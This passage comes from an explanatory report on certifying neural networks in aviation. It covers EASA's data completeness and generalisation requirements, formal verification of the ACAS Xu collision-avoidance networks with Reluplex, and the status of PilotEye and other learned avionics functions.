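The data must also be complete, which means covering the whole operational design domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide each parameter's range into bins and count the data points in every combination of bins. Dividing each of the estimator's four inputs into ten bins gives 10⁴ = 10,000 cells. Suppose the applicant has 500,000 readings, an average of 50 per cell, but 800 cells are empty.

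Engineers first have to find out why each cell is empty:

| Why the cells are empty | Cells | What the applicant can do | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engine cannot reach these conditions | 520 | Exclude them as infeasible | A physical argument that includes rapid changes and faults |
| The engine can reach them, but the system does not need an estimate there | 160 | Narrow the design domain | The system detects these conditions and ignores the estimate |
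| The system needs an estimate, and engineers can run an engine there | 70 | Collect new data | The test engine and sensors are representative |
| The system needs an estimate, but a test would be dangerous or impractical | 50 | Use simulated data | The simulation is accurate in these conditions |

High fuel flow with low core speed is impossible in steady running, but it can occur briefly when the pilot pushes the throttle forward. The acceleration schedule normally limits how far fuel flow can rise ahead of core speed, so a fault in the engine controller could take the engine into a cell that the applicant had excluded on physical grounds. The applicant would be wise to have the system check whether the engine has entered an excluded cell.

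Narrowing the domain is easy on paper, but the rest of the system then has to cover the conditions left out. In those 160 cells, the crew would get no warning of a drifting sensor. If that is unacceptable, the applicant has to provide another way to check the sensor or collect the missing data.

The applicant could use a detailed engine simulation for the last 50 cells. EASA accepts synthetic data as a supplement where appropriate. It treats surrogate models, which imitate a slower and more accurate model, as a special case, and their test data may come entirely from the model they imitate. Such a test cannot reveal errors in the original model, so EASA asks the applicant to establish how accurate that model is and to deal with any uncertainty the imitation adds.

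An applicant might also argue that the network can safely interpolate across a gap. Suppose its error is 5 °C in the nearest cell with data. A calculation of its slope shows that the estimate can change by at most 12 °C between there and the empty cell, while engine physics limits the change in the real temperature to 10 °C. The error in the empty cell could then be as large as

5 + 12 + 10 = 27 °C

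which exceeds the 15 °C limit. The argument would work only across a smaller gap or with tighter bounds on the two slopes.

After these steps the design domain has 9,320 cells, all containing data. This is still weaker evidence than it may seem, because the applicant chose the bin size. Five bins per input would give only 625 cells, each combining 16 of the original ones, and many gaps would disappear without any new measurements. Twenty bins would give 160,000 cells, with an average of about three readings each. EASA says that the number of bins should reflect the detail each parameter requires, so the applicant has to justify the number from the engine's behaviour.

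The count also doesn't show whether a parameter is missing. If all the readings came from new engines, every cell could be full and the network could still be wrong for a worn engine. Adding wear as a fifth parameter with ten bins would give 100,000 cells.

### Complete data and representative data

EASA separately requires representative data, whose distribution matches that of the conditions in which the system will operate. Among other methods, it suggests standard statistical tests. Suppose that airlines spend 60 per cent of the relevant time in cruise, 30 per cent in climb and 10 per cent in descent, and that a set of 1,000 readings contains 640, 290 and 70 of each. The chi-square test adds up the squared differences between the actual and expected numbers, each divided by the expected number:

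40²/600 + 10²/300 + 30²/100 = 12.0

If the data had been drawn fairly, a value above 5.99 would occur only 5 per cent of the time. The set therefore probably contains too few descents. The test assumes independent readings, so engineers should not apply it to readings from consecutive seconds of the same flight.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Filling rare cells makes the data more complete but gives rare conditions more weight than they have in service. An applicant could use one test set with realistic proportions and another for rare conditions, and report the results separately.

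### Training and generalisation

Before training, the applicant specifies the type of network, the learning algorithm, the acceptable error and the computer that will do the training. Afterwards, EASA expects records of how the error fell during training and evidence that engineers can reproduce the training. The network must be complex enough to represent the engine, but not so complex that it fits the noise in the training data. EASA allows a simpler, slightly less accurate model if it meets the requirements, since it is usually easier to train and explain.

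The most mathematical objective is to provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap G is the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error in operation. For N training examples, one classic bound that EASA cites is

G < √[(d·ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

where d measures the complexity of the family of models and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For the estimator, let the error be the proportion of readings that it gets wrong by more than 15 °C. With d = 1,000, N = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.23. If the network fails on 1 per cent of its training data, the applicant can claim only that it will fail on less than 24 per cent of readings in service. Reducing the bound to one percentage point would take about 124 million independent examples.

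EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models such as neural networks, unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large test set instead, because engineers can then calculate a bound that does not depend on the model's complexity. A simple version for n test examples is

G < √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

where G is now the amount by which the error in operation can exceed the error on the test set. With 100,000 independent examples and the same δ, this gives 0.005, or half a percentage point.

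Half a percentage point is still a lot in aviation. To show with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than one reading in 100,000 is wrong, the applicant would need about 460,000 independent test readings without a failure. These calculations also assume that service conditions match the test data. If an airline moves its aircraft to a hotter region, the bound may no longer hold.

### Verifying the trained network

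Engineers next measure the network's performance on the test set and check it against each requirement. If the results are poor, they can improve the data or the training and try again. But EASA warns that doing so may invalidate the test set, because the engineers have used its results to design the network. They may need to collect a new test set.

EASA distinguishes the stability of the learning algorithm from the stability of the trained network. To test the learning algorithm, engineers might replace some training data, start from different random weights and train the estimator again. If five versions trained this way agree within 2 °C in cruise but differ by 20 °C at high altitude and low power, the training data probably do not determine the temperature there. To test the trained network, engineers add realistic sensor noise to its inputs and check that the estimate does not jump.

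They also test robustness with extreme conditions, inputs from outside the design domain and adversarial inputs, which are chosen to make the network fail. EASA considers formal proofs promising for this purpose, but noted in 2024 that they seemed limited to small regions around particular inputs.

### Moving the network to the aircraft's computer

Engineers usually train a network on a powerful computer in a research environment. To prepare it for the aircraft, they freeze the weights, remove everything used only for training and convert the result to a format the target computer can run. They may also round the weights to save memory. If rounding noticeably changes the estimator's output, EASA treats the rounding as part of training, and the engineers have to verify the changed network.

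From this point conventional software assurance applies again. EASA refers applicants to AMC 20-115D, its guidance for using DO-178C. The program that multiplies inputs by weights therefore still needs requirements, tests and code coverage. Many developers use graphics processors for large networks, but their timing can be hard to predict and existing guidance does not cover them. A network with four inputs could avoid these problems by running on an ordinary processor.

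Engineers then run the test set on the target computer and explain any difference from the earlier results. They also test the network together with the systems and sensors around it.

Finally, the applicant checks that the verification was adequate. EASA asks whether the test set covers the whole design domain, and whether the performance evaluation covers all pairs of parameters. The estimator's four inputs form six pairs, each with 10 × 10 combinations of bins, or 600 in total. As few as 100 well-chosen test points could cover all 600, but they would fall in only 1 per cent of the cells. Pair coverage could therefore miss an error that occurs only when altitude, fuel flow and core speed are all unusual, so it is useful only alongside the check that the test set covers the whole domain.

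### What replaces traceability

Under DO-178, a reviewer can trace a requirement down to the code that implements it. SAE International and EUROCAE say that people cannot directly understand a complex machine-learning model or trace its machine-generated low-level design directly to what the system is supposed to do. For example, no weight in the estimator corresponds to the requirement for an error below 15 °C.

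Learning assurance supplies other links:

| Reviewer's question | Gain schedule | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Where does this number come from? | An engineer's calculation for one flight condition | A recorded training run on identified data |
| Is the number correct? | Check the calculation | Measure the network's error on separate data |
| Where does the design apply? | Between the stored breakpoints | Inside the operational design domain |
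| Does the program match the design? | Trace the code to the requirements and test it | Trace the code to the frozen model and test it |

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on proposed Issue 03, explains that EASA describes the operational domain and operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The applicant can show that the network was operating within the limits in which engineers tested it when it produced an output, but not that the output came from a particular rule.

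The estimator is harder to correct than Chiang's fuzzy selector, in which a reviewer could question a single row of weights and have it changed. If a reviewer finds conditions in which the estimator performs badly, the usual remedy is to change the data and retrain the whole network, which may alter its estimates elsewhere.

EASA accepts that learning assurance may not make complex models transparent enough, so it adds objectives for explaining a model to engineers, certifiers and accident investigators. It also expects applicants to reduce the risk that remains when they cannot fully explain how a model works. For the estimator, this risk is already reduced because the engine controller does not use its output.

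### What EASA excludes or defers

Issue 02 does not cover online learning. EASA says it will not accept applications involving it "at this stage", and tells applicants to confirm that their system cannot do it. This rules out the F-15 networks that learned in flight. It is less clear whether it also rules out adaptive controllers like those on the F/A-18, whose adjustment formulas were written by engineers, because Issue 02 covers only machine learning. Such controllers would still face the difficulties with DO-178 that Jacklin and Wilkinson et al. described.

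A manufacturer can still improve a network after delivery by collecting flight data, retraining on the ground and submitting a new frozen version. Under EASA's objectives for reused models, it must repeat much of the verification. To use the estimator in new operating conditions, for example, it would have to gather data for those conditions and meet most of the training and testing objectives again.

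EASA also excludes the most critical functions for now. It will initially accept networks only up to level C if they use supervised learning, in which each training example includes the correct answer. The limit is level D for unsupervised learning, which has no such answers. Since the FAA normally expects level A for turbine engine software, a network that set the fuel flow would be far outside these limits. The F-15's fixed network of 1999 would probably be outside them too, because the flight controller depended on it.

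In conventional systems, manufacturers can sometimes give one component a lower level because an independent component protects against its failure. Issue 02 does not allow this reduction for the parts that contain machine learning. A manufacturer therefore could not use a run-time monitor to justify developing a level A network to level C. This restriction is significant because the Simplex architecture that Rushby discussed relies on that kind of protection.

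In its August 2025 draft, the committee of SAE International and EUROCAE set the same level C limit for aircraft and likewise excluded models that adapt in service. It left out unsupervised learning. For air traffic systems, it allowed machine learning one level higher than Issue 02 does.

Issue 02 defers Level 3, which covers high autonomy, but EASA (2026) announced that the proposed Issue 03 explores it, together with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An engine control loop does not fit neatly into these levels. The pilot can move the throttle but cannot override a FADEC's individual fuel commands. A neural network issuing those commands would seem closer to Level 3 than Level 2, even though people do not usually think of a FADEC as an autonomous system.

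### Hand-written rules and fuzzy controllers

EASA writes in Issue 02 that "already certified rule-based algorithms are not the target" of its AI guidance. A fuzzy controller in which engineers wrote every rule and number therefore appears to remain under DO-178, like other software. This is an interpretation, because the passage does not mention fuzzy logic.

Proposed Issue 03 makes the boundary more important because it adds symbolic AI, which reasons from a stored base of rules and facts. According to mefby's summary, EASA separates this from traditional programs with hand-written, fully traceable rules. In symbolic AI, a reasoning engine draws its own conclusions from the knowledge base. Engineers also use the word "inference" for fuzzy logic, but Chiang's selector only calculates a weighted average from 24 fixed rules. Compiling it into a table, as General Electric's other patent proposed,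 would leave no reasoning to assess.

It is less clear whether the guidance applies to a fuzzy controller tuned by an algorithm. The genetic algorithm that Chipperfield and colleagues used to tune their engine schedules resembles machine learning, but a manufacturer could argue that it was only a design tool. In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI tools may not need qualification if their users fully and independently verify the output. Engineers could do that for these simple schedules but not for a network with thousands of weights, so in practice whether the guidance applies may depend on how completely people can check the result.

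EASA also reports that aviation's safety standards are pushing "certain applicants" back towards knowledge-based methods. This supports the idea that manufacturers expect explicit rules to be easier to certify than neural networks, but it doesn't show whether regulators approve them more readily.

### Criticisms and EASA's answers

Part of the difficulty is that manufacturers want machine learning for the problems that are hardest to specify. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) gives the examples of perceiving in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path, which conventional engineering cannot readily solve. Nobody can list all the possible backgrounds in a camera image, let alone divide them into 10,000 cells. EASA's methods suit an engine much better, because it has a few measured inputs and well-understood physics, but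 manufacturers have less need of a neural network there.

A practical objection is that nobody has defined how much data is enough. EASA has responded by drawing on research, mainly from the EU-funded Machine Learning Application Approval project. The project identified several ways to measure data completeness but, according to EASA, concluded that each case needs its own assessment, usually with extensive expert judgement. Two applicants could therefore receive different answers about similar data. EASA has also responded by limiting criticality, and says it will revisit that limit as it gains experience.

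Users outside aircraft manufacturing have asked how the new requirements fit with the old ones. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a contributor from the training industry raises the overlap between the AI Act, EASA's regulation and data protection law. EASA replied that the first proposal creates one framework for all aviation sectors and that the second will link it to each sector's existing rules. Until applicants see the second proposal, they cannot judge how much work they will have to do.

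The profession has not agreed on how to describe the problem. EUROCAE writes on its working group's page that AI systems, unlike other avionics software, have "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". This is misleading for a frozen network, which normally gives the same output for the same inputs. The committee's slides more accurately describe a deployed machine learning model as software. The uncertainty is in how well the model will handle inputs that nobody has tested.

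Proposed Issue 03 also addresses the complaint that certification considers the harm a system may cause but not the accidents it may prevent. mefby reports that EASA would let an AI system with a demonstrated net safety benefit qualify for an assurance level one step lower, subject to a decision by an EASA board. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. It might make machine learning feasible for a level B function, but a network controlling an engine's fuel at level A would remain excluded. The applicant would also have to prove the benefit, which is difficult when the accidents are rare.

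## Fixed neural networks put before certifiers

Supporters of fixed neural networks argue that a regulator can treat them much like lookup tables. Engineers have made this case for a fuel gauge and for a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Two companies, Daedalean and Avidyne, have gone further and sought certification for a camera system that detects other aircraft.

### A neural network in a fuel gauge

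Aircraft fuel tanks have irregular shapes, and the fuel shifts as the aircraft pitches and rolls, so no simple formula converts sensor readings into fuel quantity. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that engineers normally run a detailed model of the fuel system and store its results in a lookup table with one dimension for each sensor. The table needs a lot of memory and treats the sensors as independent, although their readings are often related.

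The aerospace manufacturer Goodrich and Barron Associates developed a neural network to replace the table. They trained it on data from the same detailed model and used separate data to check that it had not just memorised the training examples. They also calculated limits on how sharply its output could change, and then fixed the weights.

A neural network can need much less memory than a lookup table. Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, gives the number of stored values as np + 2p + 1 for a network with n inputs and p hidden units. A network with five inputs and 20 hidden units would need 141 values, while a table with ten points for each input would need 100,000.

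Zakrzewski argues that critics confuse training, which can be unpredictable, with running a trained network, which is always deterministic. If a regulator can certify a lookup table, it should also be able to certify a network that provably gives almost the same answers. His method compares the two at a grid of test points and calculates how far apart they could be in between. The F-15 calculation described earlier used only a limit on the network's slope. Zakrzewski also compares the slopes of the network and the table, which gives a much tighter result. With one input, the difference at a distance d from a test point is at most

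|e| + |s|·d + ½c·d²

where e is the difference at the test point, s is the difference in slope there, and c limits how quickly that difference in slope can change. Suppose that the input runs from 0 to 1 with test points 0.1 apart, so that d is at most 0.05. If e is 1 kg of fuel, s is 5 and c is 200, the two can differ by at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 kg. If the engineer knew only that the network and the table each had a slope of at most 100, the limit would be 11 kg. (These numbers are invented.)

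The number of test points grows rapidly with each added input, as it does for the F-15's fixed network. Zakrzewski also acknowledges that if the model of the tank is wrong, the network will be wrong, as happened with the F-15's nozzles. The guarantee covers only sensor readings that the model could produce, and a failed sensor might give a combination that no real quantity of fuel would cause.

Wilkinson and colleagues thought that a fixed network raised much the same concerns in operation as the conventional table, as long as engineers had thoroughly reviewed its nonlinear behaviour. They do not mention an approval in their account of the fuel gauge. Zakrzewski (2001), in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy*, wrote that a reputation for unpredictability had held back neural networks in safety-critical uses. Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification of performance of a neural network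 estimator*, extended the verification method "with a view to its use on commercial aircraft". These papers are good evidence that a manufacturer was preparing for certification, but not that it succeeded.

### The ACAS Xu tables and networks

Large airliners have to carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. Its intended successor, ACAS X, has a version for unmanned aircraft called ACAS Xu. For horizontal avoidance, ACAS Xu can advise a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second) to the left or right, or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict.

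The designers of ACAS Xu used an optimisation method to calculate the expected cost of each advisory in every situation on a grid, and stored the results in tables. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid of 41 distances, 39 values for each of two angles, 12 speeds for each aircraft and 10 values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each of the five tables, one for each possible previous advisory, therefore covers about 90 million situations.

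The tables need more than 2 gigabytes of memory, but recent versions of one widely used type of flight management computer have only 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to imitate the tables, each for one previous advisory and one range of times. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the networks together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 units and five outputs, which makes about 13,300 weights and offsets.

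Earlier certification work on collision avoidance included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought this was not enough for the networks, because a network accepts any value within a continuous range and could behave badly between the tested points.

### How a solver covers a whole region

The ACAS Xu networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z. If z is positive, the unit is active and outputs z; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. If an engineer fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a set of linear formulas, and the standard simplex algorithm can determine whether any input in a chosen region breaks a given rule. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a solver has to avoid checking most of them.

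Katz and colleagues illustrate their solver, Reluplex, on a network with one input x and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, −x), y = h₁ + h₂

They say its output always equals its input, but their equations give the absolute value of x, so this is true only when x is not negative.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver searches for a counterexample, an x in that range with y above 1. Each hidden unit can output at most 1, which shows only that y is at most 2. The solver therefore splits the problem on the state of the first unit:

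| First unit | Second unit | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, so x is at least 0 | Outputs 0 | y = x | 1 |
| Inactive, so x is at most 0 | Active, or outputs 0 | y = −x | 1 |

Neither case allows y above 1, so the rule holds for every x in the range.

Reluplex reduces the number of splits by letting a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, then repairing the mismatch. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the solver looks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y of at least 0.5. It starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5. To match, it raises the first unit's output, then that unit's input, then x. The second unit's input becomes −0.5, which is consistent with its output of zero, so the solver has found x = 0.5 without splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10 per cent of the units was often enough to determine the state of all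 the others.

### What the solver proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. The advisory with the lowest score is the one the system gives.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict has a score below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, time ran out for 4 | 110 hours |
| Clear of conflict is never the worst option in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
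| No clear of conflict when the intruder is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 each | Proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
| Strong right turn if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| No strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Time ran out | – |
| Clear of conflict or weak left when vertical separation is large and the last advisory was weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
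| Consistent advice in three other regions | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |

The listed times add up to about ten days. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 counterexamples to the second property acceptable because the networks tend strongly to repeat their previous advisory. That may be right, but in a certification project the engineers would have to rewrite the requirement and explain why the first version was wrong. The other counterexample confirmed an error that had also appeared in simulations. Katz and colleagues planned to correct it by retraining the network, and would then have to repeat every proof for that network.

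They also tested whether small changes to the inputs could change the advisory. For one situation, the solver found such a change when each input could move by up to 0.05 on the network's scale, and proved that none existed at 0.025. Proving that no such change exists in any situation requires two copies of the network, and they managed it only for small networks.

In principle, certifiers already accept this kind of evidence. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points to DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C. It adds that Reluplex can prove only properties that engineers can express with linear formulas. Reluplex also rounds its numbers to save time, and Katz and colleagues concede that their safeguards against rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. They suggest that a future version could produce proofs for a separate program to check.

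### How the tools have scaled

Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Later tools such as DeepPoly and α,β-CROWN gain speed by enclosing each uncertain unit between straight lines. In the two-unit example, if z lies between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Adding the limits for both units gives

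y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1

which proves the rule without any splitting. In a deep network, these limits become looser with each layer, so the tool may still have to split or leave the question undecided.

Such tools are now available in commercial engineering software. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* applies α,β-CROWN to these networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a framework for convolutional networks, the type developers often use for images. But a comparison of methods for air-to-air collision avoidance, cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, found no existing tool that was both complete (always reaches an answer) and able to handle large networks.

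Proofs about single advisories also do not establish that two aircraft will never collide, because a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how both aircraft move between them. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that nobody had proved that the 45 networks would prevent collisions from every starting position. *Verification of Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Lookup Tables* introduces tests that include the aircraft's motion, and takes the strict view that a network approximation cannot be certified unless engineers can exhaustively verify its safety.

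### The published standard uses the tables

The ACAS Xu standard kept the lookup tables rather than replacing them with the networks. EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020) refers to "the lookup tables" in the scope of its algorithm description. Boniol and colleagues describe the tables as the exact logic used in operation. EUROCAE has listed a draft revision of the standard, with a publication target of June 2026.

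Boniol and colleagues also measured how often five of the 45 networks matched the tables. The networks agreed 92 to 99 per cent of the time when the table's answer was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time when it called for a turn. The overall average can be high despite this gap. If 90 per cent of situations needed no turn, for example, a network that matched the table in 98 per cent of those and 57 per cent of the rest would match it in about 94 per cent overall.

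Some disagreements between the network and the table may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. Katz and colleagues note that a network can sometimes outperform the table, because its output varies continuously while the table's changes in steps. But if the table is the approved specification, the manufacturer has to justify every difference.

One solution is to store the correct answers for the points a network gets wrong. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, researchers at the German Aerospace Center compared networks with every point in the tables of two simplified systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. The best networks matched at least 97 per cent of the points, and a small table held the correct answers for the rest. In flight, the computer would check this table first and use the network only if it found no entry. Together, the network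 and small table were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for turns, and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

The guarantee applies only at the grid points, so the computer would have to round each measurement to the nearest grid point or risk using an unchecked answer. The simplified systems were also up to 10,000 times smaller than those in the full standards. In the turning system, for instance, both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

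Boniol and colleagues convert each table into a decision diagram instead of a neural network. The diagram is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the inputs, with branches merged when they lead to the same results. Choosing a better order for the questions reduced one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The diagram gives the same advisory as the table in every situation, although it discards the underlying scores. If it fits in the aircraft's computer, a manufacturer has little reason to ask a regulator to accept a network that approximates the table.

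### EASA's study with Collins Aerospace

In 2023 EASA published a study with Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, that examined formal methods on a less critical function: estimating the remaining life of a mechanical bearing with a neural network. The network uses a series of measurements of the bearing's condition, and maintenance staff use its estimate to help decide when to replace the part.

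The study considered properties such as stability and monotonicity. For stability, an engineer might require, to use invented figures, that a 1 per cent change in a vibration reading never changes the estimate by more than 10 hours. For monotonicity, the estimate must not increase as the vibration gets worse. A solver can search for two sets of readings that break either rule.

A bearing estimator suits this approach because engineers know from physics how its output should respond. But an estimator can have these properties and still make large errors. A network that always predicted 500 hours would be stable and would never increase its estimate as vibration rose, but it would be useless. Engineers therefore still have to measure an estimator's accuracy on separate data.

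### Daedalean's applications

Daedalean, the company that worked with EASA on the first study of learning assurance, supplies the neural network for a traffic detector called PilotEye. According to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*, Daedalean's partner Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the approval at the same time.

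PilotEye searches camera images for drones, gliders and other aircraft that may not be transmitting their position. It uses one to four cameras and combines its detections with those from TCAS and other traffic sensors (Hughes, 2023). It has assurance level C and falls under EASA's Level 1. If the network misses a glider, the pilot may still see it, and the other traffic systems continue to work.

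The schedule slipped repeatedly. In an earlier roadmap, Daedalean planned level C certification for traffic detection and visual landing guidance in 2023, and an upgrade to level B in 2024 so that the system could control the aircraft directly in an emergency landing. In June 2025, AIN (2025) reported that regulators had completed two of four audits of PilotEye and a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista, and that the company expected certification by the end of the year. In October, the pilots' association AOPA still described PilotEye as undergoing certification with both regulators.

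Daedalean and Avidyne had to certify new cameras, computers and conventional software as well as the neural network, and there was no established method for certifying the network. Their slow progress therefore does not show that the regulators objected to neural networks. Formal proofs would also be much harder than for ACAS Xu, because the model has millions of parameters, according to Hughes, and nobody can write "this image contains an aircraft" as a linear formula about pixels. Daedalean therefore has to rely more on the quality of its image data and tests.

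The FAA has also studied Daedalean's landing guidance. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes a neural network that helps pilots of small aircraft find the runway, as a backup to systems such as GPS. In flight tests it recognised runways both in and outside its training data. One purpose of the project was to assess the W-shaped learning assurance process and inform future FAA policy, so the flights were research and not an approval.

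### The FAA's roadmap

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out its general approach and distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The fuel gauge, the ACAS Xu networks and PilotEye are learned AI, while the networks that learned during the F-15's flights are learning AI.

Assurance of a learning system would have to continue after approval. The FAA favours gradual progress, starting with uses where a failure would do less harm. Like EASA's concept papers, its roadmap describes a direction. An engine maker could not use the roadmap to show that a particular network meets section 33.28.

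### The record of approvals

The examples differ in how close they came to certification:

| Learned function | Role and backup | Furthest documented stage |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel network | Replaces a lookup table in a fuel gauge | Research and a patent |
| ACAS Xu networks | Replace the tables that select avoidance turns | Prototype with formal proofs |
| Bearing-life estimator | Supports maintenance decisions | EASA study with Collins Aerospace |
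| Landing guidance | Assists the pilot as a backup to GPS and other systems | Research flights with the FAA |
| PilotEye | Alerts the pilot alongside existing traffic systems | Certification under way in October 2025 |

None of the accounts of these systems records a finished approval. But AOPA's article is more than a year old, and the FAA or EASA may have certified PilotEye since. A manufacturer could also have had a small fixed network certified inside a larger product without announcing it. These cases therefore don't show whether the United States or the European Union had certified a learned function by December 2026.

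None of the five sets an engine's fuel flow or moves an aircraft's primary control surfaces. Daedalean's planned emergency landing system would have controlled the aircraft, but level B is above the limit EASA initially set for machine learning. Commercial interest is also mainly in other uses. Mobility Engineering's *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024), which presents Daedalean's view, describes FADEC and fly-by-wire as systems that already handle lower-level functions. It proposes machine learning for tasks that have traditionally needed a human pilot, such as spotting other aircraft and finding a safe place to land.
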